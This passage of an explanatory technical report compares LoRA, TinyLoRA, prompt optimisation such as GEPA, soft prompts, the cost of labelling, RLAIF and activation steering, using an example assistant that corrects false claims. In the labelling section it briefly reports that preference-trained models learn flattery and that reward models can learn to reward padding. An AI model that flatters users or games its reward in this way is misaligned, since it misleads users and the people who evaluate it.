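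Other comparisons suggest that LoRA doesn't always match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes work by Biderman and colleagues (2024) in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, which uses far more data. The 2026 paper also reports that LoRA trails by a small margin, 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, on tasks with more than 1,000 examples when both methods share a training procedure.

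A poorly chosen learning rate can produce a large gap between plain LoRA and its variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems at a very low learning rate, compared with 52.8% for plain LoRA. With suitable settings, the advantage of such variants largely disappeared. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also concludes that plain LoRA may be sufficient once developers tune each method properly.

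### Similar scores from different weights

Two models can do equally well on the new task and still differ elsewhere. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices that each method produces, using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value.

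Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest original pieces. LoRA added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, which no longer restricted the update very much.

There is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the model's forgetting, and that its new skill hardly depends on their full strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 LoRA model trained on mathematics and cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they weakened original dimensions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

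LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But high learning rates created more intruder dimensions, which made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines recommends a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but it measured only loss on the new data and scores on mathematics problems, so its results don't show whether that higher rate increases forgetting.

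LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when a model was trained on several tasks in succession. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, especially at low ranks, because each task added its own intruders. A developer who trains the example assistant to correct false claims and later to write shorter answers may therefore get better results by keeping the two adapters separate.

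### Adapters in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with one score per answer should need very little capacity, because each score carries about one bit. One Thinking Machines run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, so its scores carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 3 million parameters. With well-chosen learning rates, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

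The same count gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions in every one of its 10,400 training steps. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the model's result, but enough capacity doesn't guarantee this, because training must also find good values for the adapter.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found that this can fail. They trained reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests:

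| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5 |
| All weights | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of weights separately | 46.6 |
| VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices | 40.7 |
| PiSSA, which starts from the strongest pieces of the original matrix | 0.2 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that plain LoRA is a poor default and that rank-1 adapters restrict reasoning too much. But their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, which puts LoRA, full fine-tuning or both at a disadvantage if LoRA works best at ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The collapse of PiSSA is harder to dismiss, because the method had worked well in supervised fine-tuning. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) concludes that design rules for LoRA may not carry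 over from supervised training to reinforcement learning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers still know little about how the adapters differ between the two kinds of training.

Other results are closer to Thinking Machines'. *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank-128 adapters achieved 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on AIME 2024 while training 1.3% as many numbers. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is about half a problem. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes Tina, a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about \$9. It also cites an experiment on LLaMA-7B in which reinforcement learning from human feedback with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. That experiment is the most relevant to the example assistant,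 since most of the other evidence comes from mathematics.

### How small an adapter can be

Morris and colleagues reduced adapters far below rank 1 with a method called TinyLoRA. It keeps the strongest $r$ pieces of the original matrix, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and learns how to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r \times r$ matrix, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model may have only a few adjustable numbers, or even one. The main experiments used $r = 2$.

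The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another study that used the same training recipe.

| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, and training 196 gave 87% of it. The paper's best-known result is less clear. It reports that training 13 numbers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, but elsewhere it lists the same model at 88.2% before training, which would make the gain only about 3 points.

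Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size, scoring 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail in the written examples, which takes up a tiny adapter's limited capacity. Results also varied by model. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 74% and a Llama model of the same size 60%, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

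Morris and colleagues suggest that such models already have the necessary knowledge and only need a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. This might also explain why very small adapters were inadequate for Yin and colleagues, whose models already reasoned at length before the experiment. Learning to correct the Sydney user may be a similarly small change for an assistant that knows the capital is Canberra, but the mathematics results don't show that it is.

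Later papers have used TinyLoRA for other purposes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it because mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems are easier to obtain when the update is very small. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses it to change how high a robot holds the objects it carries, training between a handful and a few hundred numbers. That study also compares GRPO with CMA-ES, a search method that needs no backward pass but is practical only when there are few numbers to adjust.

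Making the adapter smaller doesn't reduce the computation in a training run by much. Morris and colleagues trained an adapter of 13 numbers, which can store only 208 bits. Training it on GSM8K still meant generating 90,000 answers (four for each of 7,500 problems, over three passes), and each backward pass still went through billions of frozen weights.

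## Can the prompt be optimised in place of the weights?

A better prompt can replace some training. Finding one automatically usually takes hundreds or thousands of model runs. In the best-known comparison, optimised prompts beat short reinforcement learning runs on five of six tasks. In later tests, optimising the prompt brought no gain on some tasks, and the best evidence suggests that training the weights for longer can achieve more.

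A developer can change the prompt in three ways. The simplest is to write it by hand, without an optimisation run. The second is to have a program search for the wording that scores best on a set of examples. The third is to use gradient descent to train a soft prompt, a block of input vectors that don't correspond to words.

### How a program searches for wording

Most text searches repeat the cycle of scoring and revising described earlier. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses 100 to 300 labelled examples, half for finding failures (the training set) and half for choosing between prompts (the validation set):

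1. The program runs the model with the current prompt on the training set and collects the wrong answers.
2. A language model reads the prompt and the failed examples, and writes several revised prompts.
3. The program runs each revision on the validation set and selects the best.
4. After at most three rounds, the program tests the final prompt on separate examples.

For the example assistant, the failures would include the conversation about Sydney, and one revision might add "Correct any false statement before you answer."

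Testing 50 candidate prompts on 100 examples takes 5,000 model runs and no gradient calculations. If each conversation has 500 tokens, that is about a sixth of the computing in the earlier example of fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations, and it needs only enough memory to run the model. The search also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, because the program only has to send prompts and read answers.

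### From AutoPrompt to GEPA

AutoPrompt (2020) still used gradients. A backward pass estimated which replacement tokens would lower the loss, and forward passes tested the most promising ones. The resulting prompts were often strings of unrelated words because the loss didn't reward grammar. Automatic prompt engineering (2022) instead used a language model to generate instructions that could connect a few example inputs to their correct outputs, and a program scored these instructions. The resulting prompts were readable, and the method didn't need a backward pass.

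DSPy is a programming framework in which developers write an application as a series of model calls and let an optimiser fill in the prompts. One of its optimisers, which *PA-CoT* (2026) uses for nutrition advice, generates worked examples by running the model on training data, then adds the best of 16 candidate combinations to the prompt.

MIPROv2, another DSPy optimiser, searches for instructions and worked examples together. With 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples, one prompt has 324 possible combinations, and an application with two prompts has about 105,000. Because testing all of them would take too much computing, MIPROv2 fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier tests and uses it to choose which combination to test next.

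*GEPA* (2025), by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, introduced an optimiser that learns more from each run. A language model reads the full record of a few attempts, including the reasoning and written feedback on what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. For the Sydney user, the feedback might be that the reply began with "You are right", a detail that a score of 0 leaves out. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same small batch, usually three examples, and runs it on the whole validation set only if it improves on the old one. It therefore rejects most bad prompts after only a few runs.

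GEPA also keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt is better overall on the same examples. It picks the next prompt to revise from this group at random, with a higher chance for prompts that lead on more examples. GEPA can therefore keep both an instruction that works best when users are wrong and another that works best when they are right, whereas a search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would abandon one of them. On four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

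### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
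| HoVer: finding the documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scores 5.9 points higher on average, with 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to test candidate prompts on the validation set, and learned from only 79 to 737 training rollouts per task. It also made 17 to 90 calls per task to the language model that rewrites prompts. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1 mini, running GEPA on all six tasks cost \$86.

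However, the GRPO runs were small. With Khatri and colleagues' standard settings for reinforcement learning, a run generates 24,000 answers in about 31 steps. GRPO barely changed the HotpotQA score and slightly lowered the IFBench score, so it had hardly learned these tasks. It also received only scores, whereas GEPA received written feedback, such as a list of the documents the system had failed to find. The main runs trained LoRA adapters, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap with full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer. The comparison is good evidence that written feedback makes better use of a few thousand rollouts, but much weaker evidence about longer training.

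Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, gave reinforcement learning more time, up to 1,500 steps. Their team included Agrawal, and they conclude that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Alternating between the two worked best. They fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier to each run and estimated its ceiling:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | With GEPA |
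|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Difficult HoVer claims | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The combined runs matched reinforcement learning's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. They also kept the model closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence at the same score, because part of the change was in the prompt instead of the weights.

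Training doesn't always transfer a prompt's gains to the weights. In *P^2O* (2026), the model in training scored 24.4% on hard problems with prompts that a stronger model had helped to improve, compared with 16.2% with prompts it had improved by itself. But only a fraction of the gain from the stronger prompts carried over, apparently because they drew out reasoning too far from what the model could produce unaided.

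### What later tests found

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Neither model improved on HotpotQA. DeepSeek's score fell slightly, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line prompt it had started with.

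The HotpotQA result doesn't directly contradict the original result. Agrawal and colleagues optimised a system that had to search for its documents, while these models were given ten paragraphs that included the ones they needed. The models already scored above 80% before optimisation, which left less room for a better prompt to help.

The researchers also checked every MATH-500 answer that changed for DeepSeek. Eighteen went from wrong to right. In 12 of these, the model had originally used up its token limit without giving a final answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a format that the grader rejected, such as 106 without a degree sign. They found no case where the new prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical error. Complete answers in the right format are useful, but the higher score doesn't mean the model became better at mathematics.

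### Overfitting to the scoring set

When a program tests many prompts on the same examples and keeps the best, part of the winner's lead is luck. If no candidate is really better than the original, Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the best one will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ the number of candidates. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. Suppose the 50 candidates for the example assistant each change the outcome in 9% of conversations, half for the better and half for the worse, so that $\sigma = 0.3$. On 100 conversations, the winner would seem about 8 points better than the original. With 1,000 conversations, the false gain would shrink to about 3 points. The formula treats the candidates as independent, so it may overstate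 the effect when they resemble each other.

GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek on HotpotQA gained 1.3 points on the validation set, well below the estimated 3.8 points that luck alone could produce, and the gain disappeared on new questions. A larger gain can disappear too. SkillOpt is an optimiser that edits a document of advice for the model. Its document for Qwen raised the score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the questions used for selection, but lowered it from 82.2 to 78.9 on new questions.

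Sometimes the overfitting is visible in the prompt itself. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and was organised as lessons from individual tasks. It appeared to contain details specific to those tasks, and the agent did worse on other tasks.

Results also vary from run to run. *MAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that GEPA scored 34.0 ± 7.0% over five runs on difficult school mathematics, with only 50 test questions. In the same paper, MIPROv2 lowered a score from 71.1% to 68.9%. For the code-rewriting system in *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), no MIPROv2 candidate beat the handwritten prompt. Developers therefore need to compare the best prompt from the search with a good handwritten one, on examples that the search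 never used.

Larger validation sets reduce the effect of luck, but testing each candidate then takes more computing. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explores more revisions and runs fewer full validations, 20 instead of GEPA's 30, to make better use of the budget. Its variants had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

### Training vectors instead of words

A soft prompt can use any vector, not only the embeddings that belong to tokens, so gradient descent can adjust it in small steps. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the user's text and $P$ a matrix whose rows are the trainable vectors. Prompt tuning places $P$ in front of the text and minimises the usual loss on example answers:

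$$\min_{P}\; -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid [P;\,E(x)],\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay frozen. Twenty vectors of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, about 0.001% of a model with 8 billion weights. The rank-8 LoRA adapters described earlier have about 270 times as many.

A training step still takes a lot of computing, because the soft prompt enters before the first layer and the loss is computed after the last layer. The backward pass has to go through every layer in between to find the slopes for $P$. Like LoRA, prompt tuning therefore saves only about a third of the computing in a step, and the program still has to store activations.

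*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced a version that places trained vectors in front of the text at every layer. It trained only 0.1% as many parameters as the model has, but on text generation it matched full fine-tuning with the full dataset and beat it with little data. However, when data is scarce, the result depends heavily on the vectors' starting values, according to the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021). Starting from the embeddings of real words works better.

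In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant simplified the method by training vectors only at the input. In their experiments with Google's T5 models, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only once the models had billions of weights. Large models also needed few vectors. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), the T5 model with 11 billion weights did as well with 5 vectors as with 150.

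Soft prompts are hard to inspect. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) reports that the tokens nearest to the trained vectors form meaningful groups, but they don't form a readable instruction. A developer couldn't tell from the vectors whether a soft prompt makes the example assistant check claims or simply contradict everyone.

### What carries over, and what a prompt can't add

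Text prompts can work on models other than the one they were optimised for. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts GEPA had found for Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 mini directly. A soft prompt doesn't transfer this way, because its vectors are meaningful only in one model's embedding space, and another model may use vectors of a different width.

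A prompt can supply missing facts, such as a list of capitals, and bring out skills the model already has, but it can't give the model a skill that its weights don't support. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to optimise Qwen3-8B's prompt for noughts and crosses. The model's rating rose but remained well below that of a simple program. Its play also became repetitive. Against one opponent, it played only 6 different games in 200, compared with 96 before. The paper concludes that better knowledge of the game would require changing the weights, though the experiment covers only one small model.

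The example assistant faces a similar limit, because it has to judge whether a claim is true before correcting it. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested GEPA and other methods on questions with false assumptions. GEPA was among the methods that caught the most false assumptions, but in almost every setting, methods that caught more also wrongly corrected more true assumptions.

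The researchers traced this to weak fact-checking. Without outside documents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recognised 93% of false claims about cancer but accepted only 33% of true ones. On simpler facts from the database Wikidata, it recognised 92% of false claims and accepted 74% of true ones.

They also examined 100 real user questions and found false assumptions in only about 13%. A grading model had scored the answers from 1 to 5. If questions with false assumptions are weighted at 13%, a loss of 0.6 points on the rest would cancel even the largest possible gain on them, 4 points. With this weighting, the best method was to ask the question without mentioning false assumptions. A prompt search for the example assistant therefore needs a scoring set in which most questions contain no false assumptions.

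## What does the training data cost, and can models supply it?

An ordinary human comparison of two answers costs a developer roughly \$2 to \$12, and a task written by an expert can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. In a small alignment project, human labels cost far more than computing, but the largest AI companies spend more on computing. A language model can supply a simple label for about a tenth of a cent. Its labels often agree with people's judgements about as well as people agree with each other, but they also reflect the model's biases, such as a strong preference for longer answers.

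### What one item costs

Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare two answers. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist who rates chatbot answers on the platform Outlier, mostly for \$17 to \$20 an hour. At \$20 an hour, a comparison that long costs \$2.33 in wages.

Finding and supervising people adds to the cost. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has an AI system interview applicants, pays \$250 for referrals and makes contractors install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The software is meant partly to stop contractors from using AI to do the work, as some have done. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue.

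Checking the data adds to the cost of writing it. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertises \$50 an hour for writing mathematics questions. Other mathematicians must approve each question. These reviews make up half of the tasks and pay \$25 an hour.

Unusable answers can raise the cost of human-labelled data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a cost of \$40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers kept only some workers' answers but had to pay everyone, which raised the price to \$93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at \$68.75, but less per usable example.

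If $w$ is the hourly wage and $t$ the hours per item, then

$$\text{cost per usable item} = \frac{w\,t\,(1+q)}{s\,k}$$

where $q$ is the cost of checking relative to labelling, $s$ is the share of the developer's payment that reaches the workers, and $k$ is the share of items that are usable. The table uses $q = 0.5$, $s = 0.65$ and $k = 0.44$, in line with the figures above. The expert column follows a project in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, where at least 300 people earned \$100 an hour for questions that took about two hours each.

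| Running total | Ordinary comparison | Expert question |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | \$2.33 | \$200 |
| With checking | \$3.49 | \$300 |
| With the supplier's share | \$5.37 | \$462 |
| With discarded items | \$12 | \$1,050 |

The overheads come from different projects, so the totals only illustrate how they multiply. Better screening would reduce the discards. Some platforms pass the loss on to workers; in Reboot's account, a mathematician earns nothing for a question the model solves quickly. Still, the expert total is within the range of market prices. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry, report that a task for reinforcement learning usually costs \$200 to \$2,000. One founder told them that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality.

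Hourly rates differ greatly by profession. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from The Verge, reports about \$30 for work on the platform of Surge AI, another large supplier. Bethan Staton of the *Financial Times* puts the average at Mercor at \$95, while the company's own figure is \$111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Dermatologists can earn up to \$250 there. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers \$400 in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

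Pay depends as much on the platform as on the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a December 2026 count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. The median advertised rate was \$300 on one platform and \$24 on another. Workers may also earn less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a company that offered Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers reported pay as low as €3.

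### Does labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. They added up the revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, and divided it by the cost of the final training runs for six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. They also present individual cases for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries.

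| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | about 140,000 | 600 |
| Computing | \$500,000 | \$360 |
| Data, at \$100 per item | \$14 million | \$60,000 |
| Data cost divided by computing cost | 28 | 167 |
| Price per item at which the two costs are equal | \$3.57 | \$0.60 |

The \$100 price is an assumption, low for new expert tasks and high for ordinary comparisons. It is also hypothetical for MiniMax-M1, because the company didn't disclose its labelling costs and may not have used human labels. Zhu and Kang say the price applies only if people, not another model, produced the labels. They note that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if the true price were \$10.

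The 3.1 ratio is weaker, because its two sides measure different things. The labelling companies' revenue includes work for models that were never released and for other customers, such as Scale's labelling of data for self-driving cars. The computing figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If the companies behind the six models had similar shares, counting all their research and development computing would lower the ratio to between 0.3 and 0.7.

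Total spending also suggests that computing costs more than data. In 2024, Surge reportedly took in more than \$1 billion and Scale \$870 million, while OpenAI alone spent about \$5 billion on computing for research and development. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to remain far higher than spending on reinforcement learning tasks. They cite an estimate by Mechanize, which sells such tasks, that developers spend about \$2,400 on computing for each one. MiniMax spent less than \$4 per item, so the balance between computing and data costs depends heavily on how long a developer trains on each item.

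Forecasts of data spending differ. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that payments to outside data suppliers total roughly \$7 billion a year and expects AI companies to spend more than \$100 billion a year on data by 2030. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI expected its annual spending on training data to fall from \$500 million to \$200 million towards the end of the decade.

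*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that paying people to write a model's whole training dataset from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Developers avoid this cost because most of the text already exists.

For a small alignment project, Zhu and Kang's conclusion holds by a wide margin. Suppose the example assistant has 8 billion weights, and a developer corrects it with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, with conversations of 500 tokens. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about processors and rental prices, one pass through the data costs less than a dollar. The labels cost more than \$10,000 at \$5.37 each. Failed runs and testing add to the computing bill, but they would have to make it ten thousand times larger to match the cost of the labels.

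### Letting a model do the labelling

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to reduce the need for human labels on harmful answers. Developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and is then trained on the rewritten versions through SFT. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. The original system still used human labels for helpfulness.

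Training on such judgements became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers at Google later compared it with RLHF on summaries and dialogue and found similar results. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) cites both projects as evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback, produces comparable results and is easier to scale.

Many developers now have people write the grading criteria and a model apply them. *Feeding the machine* describes rubrics with more than a dozen criteria, which often take an expert 10 hours or more to write. At \$100 an hour, a 10-hour rubric costs \$1,000 in wages. A model can then use it to score any number of answers to the same prompt, whereas a human comparison covers only one pair of answers.

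Labels from a model cost far less than labels from people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. Comparing two long answers would cost more, whether a person or a model did it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss, so today's prices may understate the real cost of using a model.

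The quality of these labels depends on the task and on how people supervise the model. For *TaP* (2025), researchers compared preference labels on 300 samples. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and agreement between people and models was similar or higher, reaching 90.33% for one combination. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several ways of labelling against preferences that people had already verified:

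| Who labels | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant samples retrieved for each case | 93% | 84% |

A model alone did worst, especially where tastes differ, and combinations of people and models beat people working without tools. Part of the combinations' lead may come from the test itself, because a method scores better when it resembles the way people verified the labels.

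### What the labels inherit

In the *TaP* experiment, models' judgments matched each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure. This agreement may reflect reliable judgments, shared preferences, or both. If the models share preferences, combining their votes won't cancel the resulting errors.

A preference for longer answers is the clearest example of a shared bias. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* paired correct answers with wrong ones that a model had made longer. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in only 3.9% of these pairs and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 1.4%, compared with 50% for random choice. The pairs were designed to exploit this bias, so ordinary data would contain far fewer such errors. But a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels could still learn to reward padding.

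A model that labels training data also passes on its gaps in knowledge. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will favour an answer that agrees with a user who says so. Human labels have related faults. According to *Feeding the machine*, models trained on people's preferences readily learn tricks such as telling users that they have made an excellent point.

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that text written by models is less diverse than text written by people, and that companies should pay thinkers from different moral traditions to write out their reasoning. The post includes no measurements.

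Filtering removes some bad labels but leaves others. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, kept a pair only if all three of the model's judgements agreed. People then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where they reached a consensus, the model's label matched it for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones, though the sample was small.

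### Getting more from fewer labels

A developer can save money by asking people only about the most informative pairs, an approach called active learning. A choice that the current reward model already predicts with 95% confidence provides 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an evenly matched pair. In the hate-speech study, 530 human labels chosen by active learning cost \$44, while the full set of 3,800 cost \$316.

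This approach conflicts with the unanimity filter, which discards the pairs that are hardest for models. Some of those pairs are hard because the model lacks a fact that a person could supply, and these are worth paying a person to label. Others are hard because people disagree about them too, so one more opinion does little to settle them. Asking two or three people about a sample of the pairs on which models disagree would help a developer distinguish the two kinds.

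Annotators can also give more information about each pair. In the text-span study, they marked the passages they liked and disliked, and a language model rewrote each disliked passage. An answer and its rewritten version formed a new preference pair. Annotating a pair this way took 455 seconds, 9% longer than a simple comparison, and produced 10.4 preference pairs on average instead of one. The extra pairs all come from the same two answers, so they provide less information than ten separate comparisons would.

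Activation Reward Models need at most 130 labelled examples and leave the model's weights unchanged. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads each example with a question such as "Does this response meet the criterion?" and the correct verdict. A program records the outputs of its attention heads, the separate units within each attention part, and averages them over the examples.
2. A search of 600 steps finds the heads whose averages are most useful for judging answers.
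3. When the model reads a new answer, the program inserts the averages at those heads. The probability that the model replies "Yes" becomes the answer's score.

On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.0% to 77.2% with 130 examples, and to 76.1% with twelve. LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples reached 73.6%, and GPT-4o scored 87.6% without any examples.

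With 80 examples of the length trick, the same model's accuracy on those pairs rose from 1.4% to 78.4%. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, reached only 49.2%, no better than chance. The examples showed the same bias that the test measured, so the result doesn't mean the method protects against biases nobody has noticed.

The researchers found that the method works best for narrow, well-defined criteria. Whether a reply corrects the user's false claim is one such criterion, so a few dozen labelled replies might be enough to build a scorer for the example assistant, provided that the underlying model knows the facts. However, the experiments only tested choosing between existing answers, not reinforcement learning with the scores.

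## How does activation steering work, and why is it called cheaper?

Activation Reward Models insert averaged activations into a model so that it can judge answers. Activation steering uses similar vectors to change a model's answers. Its inventors called it cheaper than fine-tuning because the simplest version needs no backward pass and almost no data. The developer still has to find a layer and a strength that work, and the paper that made the method known did not compare it with fine-tuning.

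### From two prompts to a vector

Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes two prompts, one with the desired property and one with its opposite. If one is shorter, the program pads it to the same number of tokens.
2. The model runs once on each prompt, and the program records the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. The program subtracts the second recording from the first, which gives one vector for each token position.
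4. It multiplies the result by the steering strength.
5. The model starts on the user's text. At the chosen layer, the program adds the result to the residual stream, beginning at the first token, and the remaining layers continue as usual.

If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the two recordings, $h$ is the residual stream for the user's text and $c$ is the strength, the later layers receive

$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

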